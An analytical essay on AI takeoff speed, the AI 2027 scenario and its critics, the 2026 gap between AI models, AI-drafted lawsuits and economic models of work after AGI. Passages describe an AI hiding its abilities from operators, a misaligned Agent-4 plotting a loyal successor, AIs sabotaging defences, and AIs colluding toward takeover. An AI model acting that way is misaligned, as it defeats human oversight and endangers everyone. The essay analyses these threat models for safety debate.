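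A reader of Hanson's post raised a more basic difficulty. The first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements. None produced an explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from nothing to about 22 kilotons of TNT. So even if laboratories improve their methods in small steps, the results may still come all at once.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI at much less than 1%. One of his reasons was that technologies rarely advance in very large jumps, rarely improve abilities broadly, and, when powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long, so a technology with all three features is rarer still. If each feature had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would occur one time in 1,000. But a commenter noted that the first two are probably correlated, since an AI that could improve itself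 would supply both. If a very large jump has a 10% chance, is broad half the time, and when broad is kept secret 30% of the time, the chance of all three is 1.5%, fifteen times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how much Hanson's conclusion depends on treating the features as independent.

### Precursors that change very little

Yudkowsky accepts that a superhuman AI will have predecessors. He points out that an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, they had a pile that almost sustained one. But he argues that a predecessor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin launched, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

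His main example of such a threshold is AI that improves AI, which he compares to a chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. At *k* = 0.999, one neutron leads to 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons in total, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. At *k* = 1.001, one neutron leads to about 22,000 in the 10,000th generation alone, and the number keeps rising. Similarly, an AI just below the threshold might make a few improvements and then get stuck, while one just above it might keep improving.

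Christiano replies that before any AI is great at self-improvement, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the mediocre one might come only a month or an hour earlier. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts the comparison with neutrons because nothing in AI research corresponds to losing them. He argues that any AI that can consistently improve itself is therefore above the threshold in some sense, and the question is how fast it improves. He also thinks that, given the long record of gradual progress, anyone who predicts a sudden jump soon needs positive evidence for it.

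Yudkowsky also often cites the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are closely related even though only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could miss a simple change that would have made them much better at it. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argues, so they would find such a change early.

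Even useful precursors might have little visible effect on the economy, because regulations and institutions slow their adoption. Yudkowsky noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. An AI might also hide its abilities. If it could conceal most but not all of what it was doing from its operators, it would have reason to behave well until it could conceal everything.

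If Yudkowsky is right, a scenario that adds a superhuman AI to something close to today's world is roughly right, because the world will look ordinary almost until the end. He expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, and then everybody to die within seconds. If Christiano is right, the same scenario leaves out years of upheaval. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who finds Christiano's world potentially more frightening because nobody in it can count on the strategic situation staying roughly the same.

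Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a good reason not to expect early effects in the GDP figures, but it is only weak evidence that rival AIs would stay ordinary. A laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to have an AI write its code. Precursors to a superhuman AI could therefore transform AI research while hospitals and building sites changed little.

### *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) develops this possibility through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. With the first of them, Agent-1, it improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. By June 2027 its researchers are working with hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month.

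The scenario specifies which tasks the AI is superhuman at, and when. In its "race" ending, an AI can do the work of the best human coder in March 2027 and all the cognitive work of AI research in August. By December, an AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

In AI 2027, the rest of the world changes too. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, American companies trailing the leader, OpenBrain, release AIs that approach the automated coder it had in January, and hiring of new programmers nearly stops. In August, the Chinese company DeepCent, which has a stolen copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2, is two months behind OpenBrain.

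Agent-4 then turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. It plans to make its successor loyal to it rather than to OpenBrain. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down, and things go better for humanity. In the other, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world and, in 2030, wipes out humanity.

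The scenario is its authors' best guess, not a confident prediction of dates. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

*AI 2027* avoids the worst faults of the company example. It has precursors, rivals and an anxious government, and it explains how the leading AI came about instead of assuming it exists. Even so, one critic argued that it keeps too much of the world unchanged.

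### Buterin's critique

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a critique of the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. Even in the bad ending, the scenario's infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world with that much medicine would also be much better at protecting itself.

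One of his illustrations comes from public health, since Consensus-1 uses disease against humanity. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, that people who learned at once that they were infected and stayed at home might cut it threefold, and that a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways might cut it 1.5-fold. Together that makes

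4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually has an estimated R₀ of 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would bring it to 1 or less. Buterin estimates the combined effect at 10- to 20-fold, and he thinks future technology could do far better.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that each measure works equally well on infections the others miss, and that all three are used everywhere. If the measures apply to only 90% of transmission, the remaining share is 0.1 + 0.9/18 = 0.15, so transmission falls less than sevenfold and a disease with an R₀ of 15 still spreads. If they apply to half, transmission falls less than twofold.

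The protection therefore depends on who installs it and how fast. Buterin argues that the assumptions of *AI 2027* apply to defenders too. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He makes the same argument about computer security, where AI could find faults in critical software before release, and about persuasion, where people could use their own AI to check what a more powerful one tells them.

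Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, though he doesn't promise that humanity would win. He also sets three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, or control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

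### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction in the scenario. He agrees that amazing technologies would appear in 2028 and 2029, but says that the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, or AIs derived from them, would develop nearly all of them. By then the leading companies would have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors. Those AIs would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. Kokotajlo admits that the race ending doesn't describe companies merging in this way, though the American projects do merge in the slowdown ending.

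Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, similarly argues that since all the defensive technology in this world comes from AI, and the best AIs are all allied, those AIs could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Buterin's argument requires many independent centres of power. Demski doubts that even hundreds of leading companies would provide them, because the companies would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

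Yudkowsky hadn't read the essay, but he had a general reply to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. By mid-2025 there were reports of chatbots drawing users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of them. He added that even Covid-19 hadn't led to massive investment in fast defences. This is a strong objection to assuming that people will install whatever defences technology makes possible, but a weaker one to the claim that they could. AI might make defences so cheap that less effort was needed, though somebody would still have to decide to install them.

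The researcher Tom Davidson agreed with Buterin on several points. He doubted that the AIs could hold back defensive technology without being detected. OpenBrain's staff, who don't want to die, could ask an early model for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. A good idea that only the humans listed would be some evidence of sabotage, which the company could then train the model to avoid.

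Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list many things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI isn't doing most of them. Few people conclude from this that the company is evil, because there is no consensus on what it should be doing. He thought people would fail to conclude that OpenBrain's AIs were evil for the same reason. Lukas Finnveden, also a researcher, objected that pressure from an entire company would be more like pressure on OpenAI from the US government and most of civil society. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, since he had imagined a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few employees were worried.

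Davidson also asked why misaligned AIs would side with one another rather than with some group of humans. Any of them could report the others for a reward, and humans can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible, while AIs plotting to break the law cannot. Finnveden replied that humans probably wouldn't offer a large share of future resources, and that once AIs were capable enough, humans could no longer tell which ones were telling the truth. Davidson accepted that people might well fail to make useful deals, but noted that it would take only a few people to make a credible offer.

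### How long a lead has to be

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome during such a rapid takeoff. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects that aligning it would set a company back more than three months.

What a lead of some months is worth depends on the speed of progress. If a capability doubles every *d* months, a company that is *L* months ahead has

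2^(*L*/*d*)

times as much of it as its rival. In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at 25 times the ordinary rate. At that speed, DeepCent's two-month lag is equivalent to about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Christiano could be right that AI progress is continuous, and a small gap could still become enormous, provided that progress speeds up enough before the rival catches up. Diminishing returns would work the other way. The authors of *AI 2027* themselves expect a very fast research effort to run into limits within weeks or months, which would give the rival time to close the gap.

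Davidson thinks a six-month lead matters much less once the physical world is involved, because building new infrastructure across a country takes years. If a takeover required three years of construction, a rival six months behind would have two and a half years to respond. A lead in designing things is therefore worth less than a lead in building them, unless the leading company can use its better designs to stop the rival from building anything. Kokotajlo expects it to do that through mergers, better products and political influence.

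### Disputes about method and disputes about facts

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in three to five pages. It was to cover defensive technology and other preparations people could start now, the point where events diverge from the original, and what happens up to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble saying who builds the defences. Nobody in the story can build the necessary tools until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI may already be undermining whoever is working on them.

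This demand about method is reasonable, because a defence isn't part of a scenario until someone specifies who builds it and when. But failing to write a convincing story would be only weak evidence against Buterin, since any detailed story is unlikely to come true, however convincing, and he needs only some step of the takeover to fail. Demski shifts the burden in the other direction, arguing that it is no use rebutting particular methods of attack because a superintelligence would probably find a better one. He may well be right, but his claim is no more specific than the claim that the defenders would find a way to stop it.

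On the most important matter of method, the two sides agree. Buterin's principle is that a writer who assumes a technology must let everyone who could use it do so. Kokotajlo never defends a world in which the other companies stand still for no reason, and his mergers are an attempt to explain why they would fall behind. Most of what remains is about facts:

- whether the leading companies will merge or stay close together
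- whether the second-best AI will be trustworthy
- how long it takes to install defences
- whether misaligned AIs would cooperate with one another.

Only the distance between the leading AIs can be measured well today.

### The gap in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out two days earlier. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain represented roughly four months of progress. But on 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, ending a lead on the index of about a week.

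Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, but by months rather than years. The lag in the table is how long ago the best closed models were at the same level. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Published | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photos | about 7 months |
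| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure, an average since January 2026, corresponds to a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (Epoch AI, 2026). The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months when the test data were public, but eight to ten months when private. One likely explanation is that some models have in effect been trained on the public tests.

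These figures fit Christiano's and Hanson's views better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano attributed surprises like AlphaGo to a lack of interest in the field and expected fewer of them once investment reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The biggest cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the leading laboratories now overtake one another within weeks.

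However, the index ranks only models that outsiders can test, and the laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by one such model on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. An outsider following public scores would not have seen this coming. Yudkowsky warns that results can jump like this while the underlying measures rise smoothly. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far apart their best internal models are, and those models are the ones that would matter in a story like *AI 2027*.

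Leads are also becoming more valuable. In his 2025 critique, Buterin wrote that the length of the tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By the formula above, a six-month lead used to let the leader's AI complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals' AI could, and now the ratio is 3.2. That is still far from a decisive strategic advantage. To stay alone for a year, the company in the example would need a much longer lead than any now visible or much faster progress.

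There is early evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about installing defences. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that wasn't at the frontier, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

By Christiano's test, AI has not transformed the world as of late 2026. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". World growth is nowhere near 19% a year. Christiano predicted an order of events, not a date, so this doesn't refute him. But if a superhuman AI like the one in the company example appeared next month, it would arrive before the economic upheaval he expects, and takeoff would probably count as fast. Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth until shortly before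 the end, so the growth figures so far don't show which of them is right.

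## How one change spreads through the economy, the law and social life

Even if only one company had a superhuman AI, courts, customers, rivals and legislators would react to it. Suppose a single law firm gets an AI tomorrow that is better than the best human lawyers at researching the law, drafting documents and predicting how judges will rule. The firm can run as many copies as it likes for a few dollars a case, but human lawyers still sign the filings and speak in court. What does the legal system look like a few years later?

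The effects of a superhuman AI could spread in a chain, from the cost of filing a claim to the public's trust in the courts. Some links are nearly certain. Others rest on patterns that have held many times before, and the rest depend on choices that no theory predicts. Data already exist for the early links because ordinary AI has made court papers cheaper to write.

### From cheaper claims to court queues

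The firm's own cost of preparing a claim almost certainly falls, since this follows from the description of the AI. The effect on clients' fees is less clear. A firm with no equal can charge slightly less than its rivals and keep the rest of the savings, which would leave a client with a $3,000 dispute hardly more able to sue than before.

The real data come from a world in which, since late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get help from a chatbot, often for free. In a scenario where only one firm has the AI, the public loses that access, so the evidence applies only if the firm sells its services cheaply to the public, which we will assume it does.

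If AI makes it easier to sue without a lawyer, people will probably file more claims. This prediction rests on one of the best-known regularities in economics, that people do more of something when it gets cheaper. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the effort of suing alone. In its model, someone with a grievance can do nothing, hire a lawyer, or sue alone, which takes some effort. AI reduces that effort. The people who change their minds are those who were already close to suing alone, so the increase should be largest in the kinds of case where many people already sued alone.

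Shah and Levy found this pattern in the US federal courts, where self-representation rose sharply in civil rights and foreclosure cases but hardly at all in patent and securities fraud cases. The table gives their figures for self-represented civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. A docket entry is an item in the court's record of a case, such as a motion or an order.

| Self-represented cases | Before AI tools | After |
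|---|---|---|
| Share of civil filings | about 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Dismissals by a judge, as a share of cases resolved within 180 days | about 60% | 63% |

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used similar data and found a change of trend rather than a sudden jump. The self-represented share was growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

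Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, because everyone got the tools at once, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies that used to bring cases on behalf of ordinary people also pulled back in 2025.

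The debt explanation fits the data badly. If it were right, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen, but it fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented filers with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The agencies' retreat may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year ending in September 2024, before the retreat began. AI probably explains a large part of the rise, though nobody can yet say how large.

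Detecting AI in the filings themselves is hard. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 federal complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their method on filings that cited nonexistent cases, which AI had almost certainly written. They still found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from nearly none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt-collection cases.

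The regularity predicts more claims, but not where people will file them. Self-represented filings in the federal district of Vermont rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Nearly all the new filers wanted a court to make the immigration service decide long-stalled applications. Guides on Reddit had told them to draft the complaint with Microsoft Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and file in Vermont because the court there was fast.

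More claims should mean longer queues, because courts can't easily add judges. In the US, for example, only Congress can create federal judgeships. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that in British employment tribunals, new claims by individuals rose 28% while the number disposed of fell 6%. With those changes, a tribunal that used to receive and dispose of 100 claims a month would add 34 to its queue every month. How much AI contributed is uncertain here too. Judges call the evidence that it did anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

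The American federal courts have not slowed down in the same way. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Yet Shah and Levy found that courts were resolving as large a share of these cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. There is a regularity linking extra work to queues, but it isn't enough to predict how much extra work a court can absorb before a queue forms.

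A superhuman AI lawyer might even shorten the queues. Today's AI helps people write complaints, but that doesn't necessarily help them win. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints with marks of AI drafting to others from the same period. Those with the marks cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) offers part of an explanation. Knowing procedure is a separate skill from legal reasoning, and people who see a chatbot do well on legal tests may assume it has both.

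The firm's AI would have both effects. It would tell people with hopeless claims not to sue, and if both sides trusted its predictions, they would have little reason to go to trial. It would also find good claims that people didn't know they had. Whether the queue ends up longer or shorter depends on which effect is larger, and we can't tell that from data on today's chatbots.

### Rules, contracts, rivals and trust

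Courts under pressure will change their rules. That much is a safe prediction, but the content of the rules depends on who makes them, and different courts have already responded to the same problem in different ways:

- British employment tribunals issued guidance in June 2026 that reinforces the high bar for interim relief, a temporary order before the full hearing, as Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*, reports.
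- A growing number of American courts warn people without lawyers that they may face penalties for using generative AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.
- North Carolina's Supreme Court left the matter to local courts, and Denning, in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, found only one trial court district in the state with an order on AI.

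Courts have so far punished the people who file an AI's mistakes. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) cites a worldwide count of more than 1,200 such cases and an order for a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. These penalties target errors such as invented citations, which a superhuman AI lawyer would rarely make. It would create a different problem, a flood of sound claims that nobody would have brought before. Legislators could respond by raising fees, narrowing the rights people sue over or paying for more judges, and their choice would depend on politics.

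Current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule, or even creating a new lower court where AI does most of the sorting of simple cases. If judges could use an AI as good as the firm's, the queue of cases might disappear. A forecaster therefore has to work out the length of the queue and the rules together, because each depends on the other.

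Contract wording would change too. A business that expects more lawsuits has a reason to send disputes to private arbitration and to close loopholes that the AI could find. Because this follows from ordinary incentives, the direction of the change is fairly safe to predict. The size of its effect depends on whether judges enforce the new clauses and whether legislators ban them. There are already slight signs of pressure on contracts. Civil filings in American state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, driven by contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Court administrators don't know whether AI contributed to the increase.

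Rival law firms will almost certainly respond, since their income depends on it. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes large firms facing a costly new kind of opponent. Employment lawsuits by people representing themselves rose 49% in a year. Lawyers seem to be writing more too. Shah and Levy found that docket entries rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case when the parties had lawyers, and they warn of an arms race.

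If the firm's rivals can get a similar AI, the result resembles Grace's courtroom, where both sides have AI lawyers, nobody gains, and judges have far more to read. This is the more likely case, because the gaps between leading AI models in 2026 are narrow. If the rivals can't get one, they have a strong reason to ask regulators to restrict the firm's AI, and the outcome depends on what the regulators decide.

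Public trust is the hardest link to predict. Michigan News Source describes a survey by the National Center for State Courts in which Americans showed little trust in AI to make courtroom decisions. People might feel differently about an AI that only advises one side. They might conclude that justice goes to whoever can afford the firm, or they might trust the courts more because people with good claims could finally bring them. Either reaction would affect whether voters support more court funding, which would affect the queues again.

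The effects would spread beyond the courts to the workplace. In Britain, one in three employers whose workplace disputes are increasing name AI-written complaints as a significant cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*. A manager who expects every grievance to arrive as a polished legal document may well deal with staff more formally from the start.

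Whether the firm prepares claims more cheaply next month depends only on the near-certain link, but rivals, regulators, judges and voters will affect whether it dominates the legal business in five years.

### Kulveit's critique of economists

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a broader version of this complaint in February 2026. He argued that most economic writing about the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading, because economists carry over assumptions that hold for human economies but might not hold after AGI. An economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. He wrote that the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to leave out.

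He gave several examples of what economists usually keep fixed:

- *Stable preferences.* Economists take what people want as given. But an AI far more capable than people might change their wants as easily as parents change a five-year-old's.
- *Property rights.* Owning something often amounts to having an entry in a database that a state is willing and able to enforce. A model that assumes secure property therefore assumes something about who holds power.
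- *The boundaries of firms.* In Ronald Coase's theory, companies exist because it is sometimes cheaper to organize work inside one than to buy it on the market. AI might cut both costs, and nobody knows what size of firm would result.
- *Countable agents.* Theories of competition assume that one can count the competitors. AIs can be copied, split and merged.
- *Capital and labour.* A tractor is capital and a farmer supplies labour. An AI can be bought and multiplied like a tractor, but it learns and makes decisions like a farmer.

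In the law-firm example, it is already unclear how to count agents. If rival firms rent copies of the same AI, one lawyer may be representing both sides in a lawsuit between their clients. Existing rules on conflicts of interest assume that one can tell lawyers apart.

Kulveit's most detailed example is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing takes time away from her better-paid legal work. Some economists infer that people will still have useful work after AGI, but this argument depends on the lawyer's hours being limited. If she could start another copy of herself for a few cents to do the typing, the secretary could charge no more than that.

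Kulveit considers AIs that replace people as efficiently as current ones replace writers of routine advertising copy. The price of human work could then fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which is a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum wage is $10. Comparative advantage would still hold, but nobody could live on the wage it guaranteed. The trouble of dealing with slow human workers could also easily exceed the value of their work, which would reduce their effective wage to zero.

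### Ten assumptions at 60%

Kulveit also put a number on the problem. He calls something a *crucial consideration* if it can reverse the result of an analysis. Suppose that an analysis takes the most common view on ten of these, and that each view has a 60% chance of being right. Then the chance that they are all right is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. He concluded that such an analysis has practically no relevance.

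The multiplication is correct only if the ten assumptions are independent, and his examples are not. If governments stay in control of AI, for instance, then property rights, firms and human preferences are all more likely to survive. Suppose there is an even chance that the world stays orderly. In an orderly world each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, and in a disorderly one 25%, so each still has a 60% chance overall. The chance that all ten hold is now

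0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 30%,

about fifty times Kulveit's figure. If the ten assumptions always stood or fell together, it would be 60%. Dependence can also work the other way. Kulveit notes that some papers combine assumptions that tend to exclude one another, and the chance that all of those hold could be below 0.6% or even zero.

The figure also applies only if an error in any one of the ten assumptions could overturn the result. If only three of them matter to the question, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³, or about 22%.

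An analysis can also reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each false assumption reverses it. Two false assumptions then cancel out, so the answer is right whenever an even number of the ten are false. If each assumption independently has a 60% chance of being true, that happens almost exactly half the time. The analysis would be no better than a coin toss, which is a serious criticism, but it would be right far more often than 0.6% of the time, the chance that all ten assumptions are true.

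So the calculation works as a warning about long lists of unstated assumptions, but not as an estimate of how often economists are wrong. To estimate that, someone would have to find the assumptions that a particular model's conclusion depends on and judge how they are related.

A commenter on the essay asked for something close to this. He agreed that rigorous models can mislead, but was disappointed that the essay gave no clear examples of models whose conclusions fail. He said that models predicting explosive growth or a shrinking share of income for workers don't seem to be undercut if AIs turn out to be consumers or to influence what people want.

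Kulveit replied by naming Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and Philip Trammell's "Capital in the 22nd Century". He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at about 1 in 1,000 for the first and 1 in 100 for the second. He also pointed to critiques of both that he had obtained from an AI model, and said he didn't want the discussion to become a dissection of individual papers. This answers only part of the challenge, because an unlikely assumption does no harm if the conclusion would be the same without it, and Kulveit's probabilities don't show whether it would be.

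### Restrepo's model

A model that takes AGI seriously makes a better test. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. AGI makes it possible to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and the supply of computing grows without limit. The amount *X* of some kind of work that gets done is then

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the computing spent on it, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour.

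Restrepo divides work into two kinds. As the economy grows, *bottleneck* work, which might include producing energy and advancing science, has to grow too, or its price will rise without limit. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

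In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*).

Here *Q* is all the computing in the economy, *H* is the computing it would take to reproduce everything people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn the value of the computing they save, which is *A* × *H* in total, so their share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 100, workers get half of all income. If *Q* then grows to 9,900, output grows fiftyfold and workers get 1% of it, although their total pay has not changed.

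Restrepo also argues that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, work as they used to, and produce more than the economy was paying them, which would not be possible if the economy were already using their labor efficiently.

The model relaxes one assumption on Kulveit's list, the division between capital and labour, by making computing and people interchangeable. It keeps most of the others. Markets are competitive, the relation between work and the value of output stays the same, and computing grows at a pace set outside the model. AI is only a resource that somebody owns, and it never owns or buys anything or tries to change the law.

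The commenter's challenge can therefore be answered for one model, though the answer differs between the model's conclusions. The commenter is right about one result. If AIs owned themselves and spent their own income, workers' share would still fall towards zero, and the only difference would be that AIs rather than human owners received the rest.

The conclusion about human welfare is less secure. Workers in a zone without AGI would still need land and energy, and Restrepo grants that his argument about wages fails if they have to compete with the AGI economy for such resources. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply. He adds that people would be better off overall even without expansion, since rents would rise and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Kulveit says economists rarely examine this assumption about property rights.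 If people lost control of the land, or if a few people owned nearly all of it, most could end up poorer even if the model's equations were correct.

This also explains why Kulveit imagines wages collapsing while Restrepo has them holding up. Wages can't fall below what workers could make by withdrawing and supporting themselves, but that limit disappears if workers must outbid AI companies for farmland and electricity.

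The law-firm example also raises a doubt about the division between bottleneck and supplementary work. Restrepo tentatively lists judicial work as supplementary. But if a growing economy produces more contracts and disputes, and only human judges may decide them, judging looks more like a bottleneck. Its classification could therefore depend on a rule about who may write court opinions.

### Chains of effects in 2026

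Three developments in 2026 show how differently AI's effects can spread.

The fastest was a government decision. A June executive order asked AI developers to join a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to their best models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Someone relying on the text of the order would not have predicted this. The law firm in the example could lose its AI just as suddenly, even in a scenario that holds today's statutes fixed, because the Commerce Department used powers it already had.

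Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American colleges fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, Business Standard reported in October. Press coverage linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Students choose a subject by guessing what the job market will be like in four years, so they are reacting partly to forecasts about AI. Their choices will reduce the supply of programmers around 2030 whether or not those forecasts come true, so a scenario set in 2030 would be wrong to assume today's workforce.

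The data centre buildout is on course to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but it has had a small effect on total output, partly because most of the money goes on imports. Furman estimates that it has raised US GDP by 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Even a very large change in one industry can therefore barely show in the national total.

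### How long the background lasts

If AI spreads slowly, a scenario can keep today's world as its background for some time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that it will spread slowly. They think AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its use, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of progress in the laboratory.

Most of their evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute the slow adoption of newer methods mainly to safety, since complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds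 of the cases in hospitals. They also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

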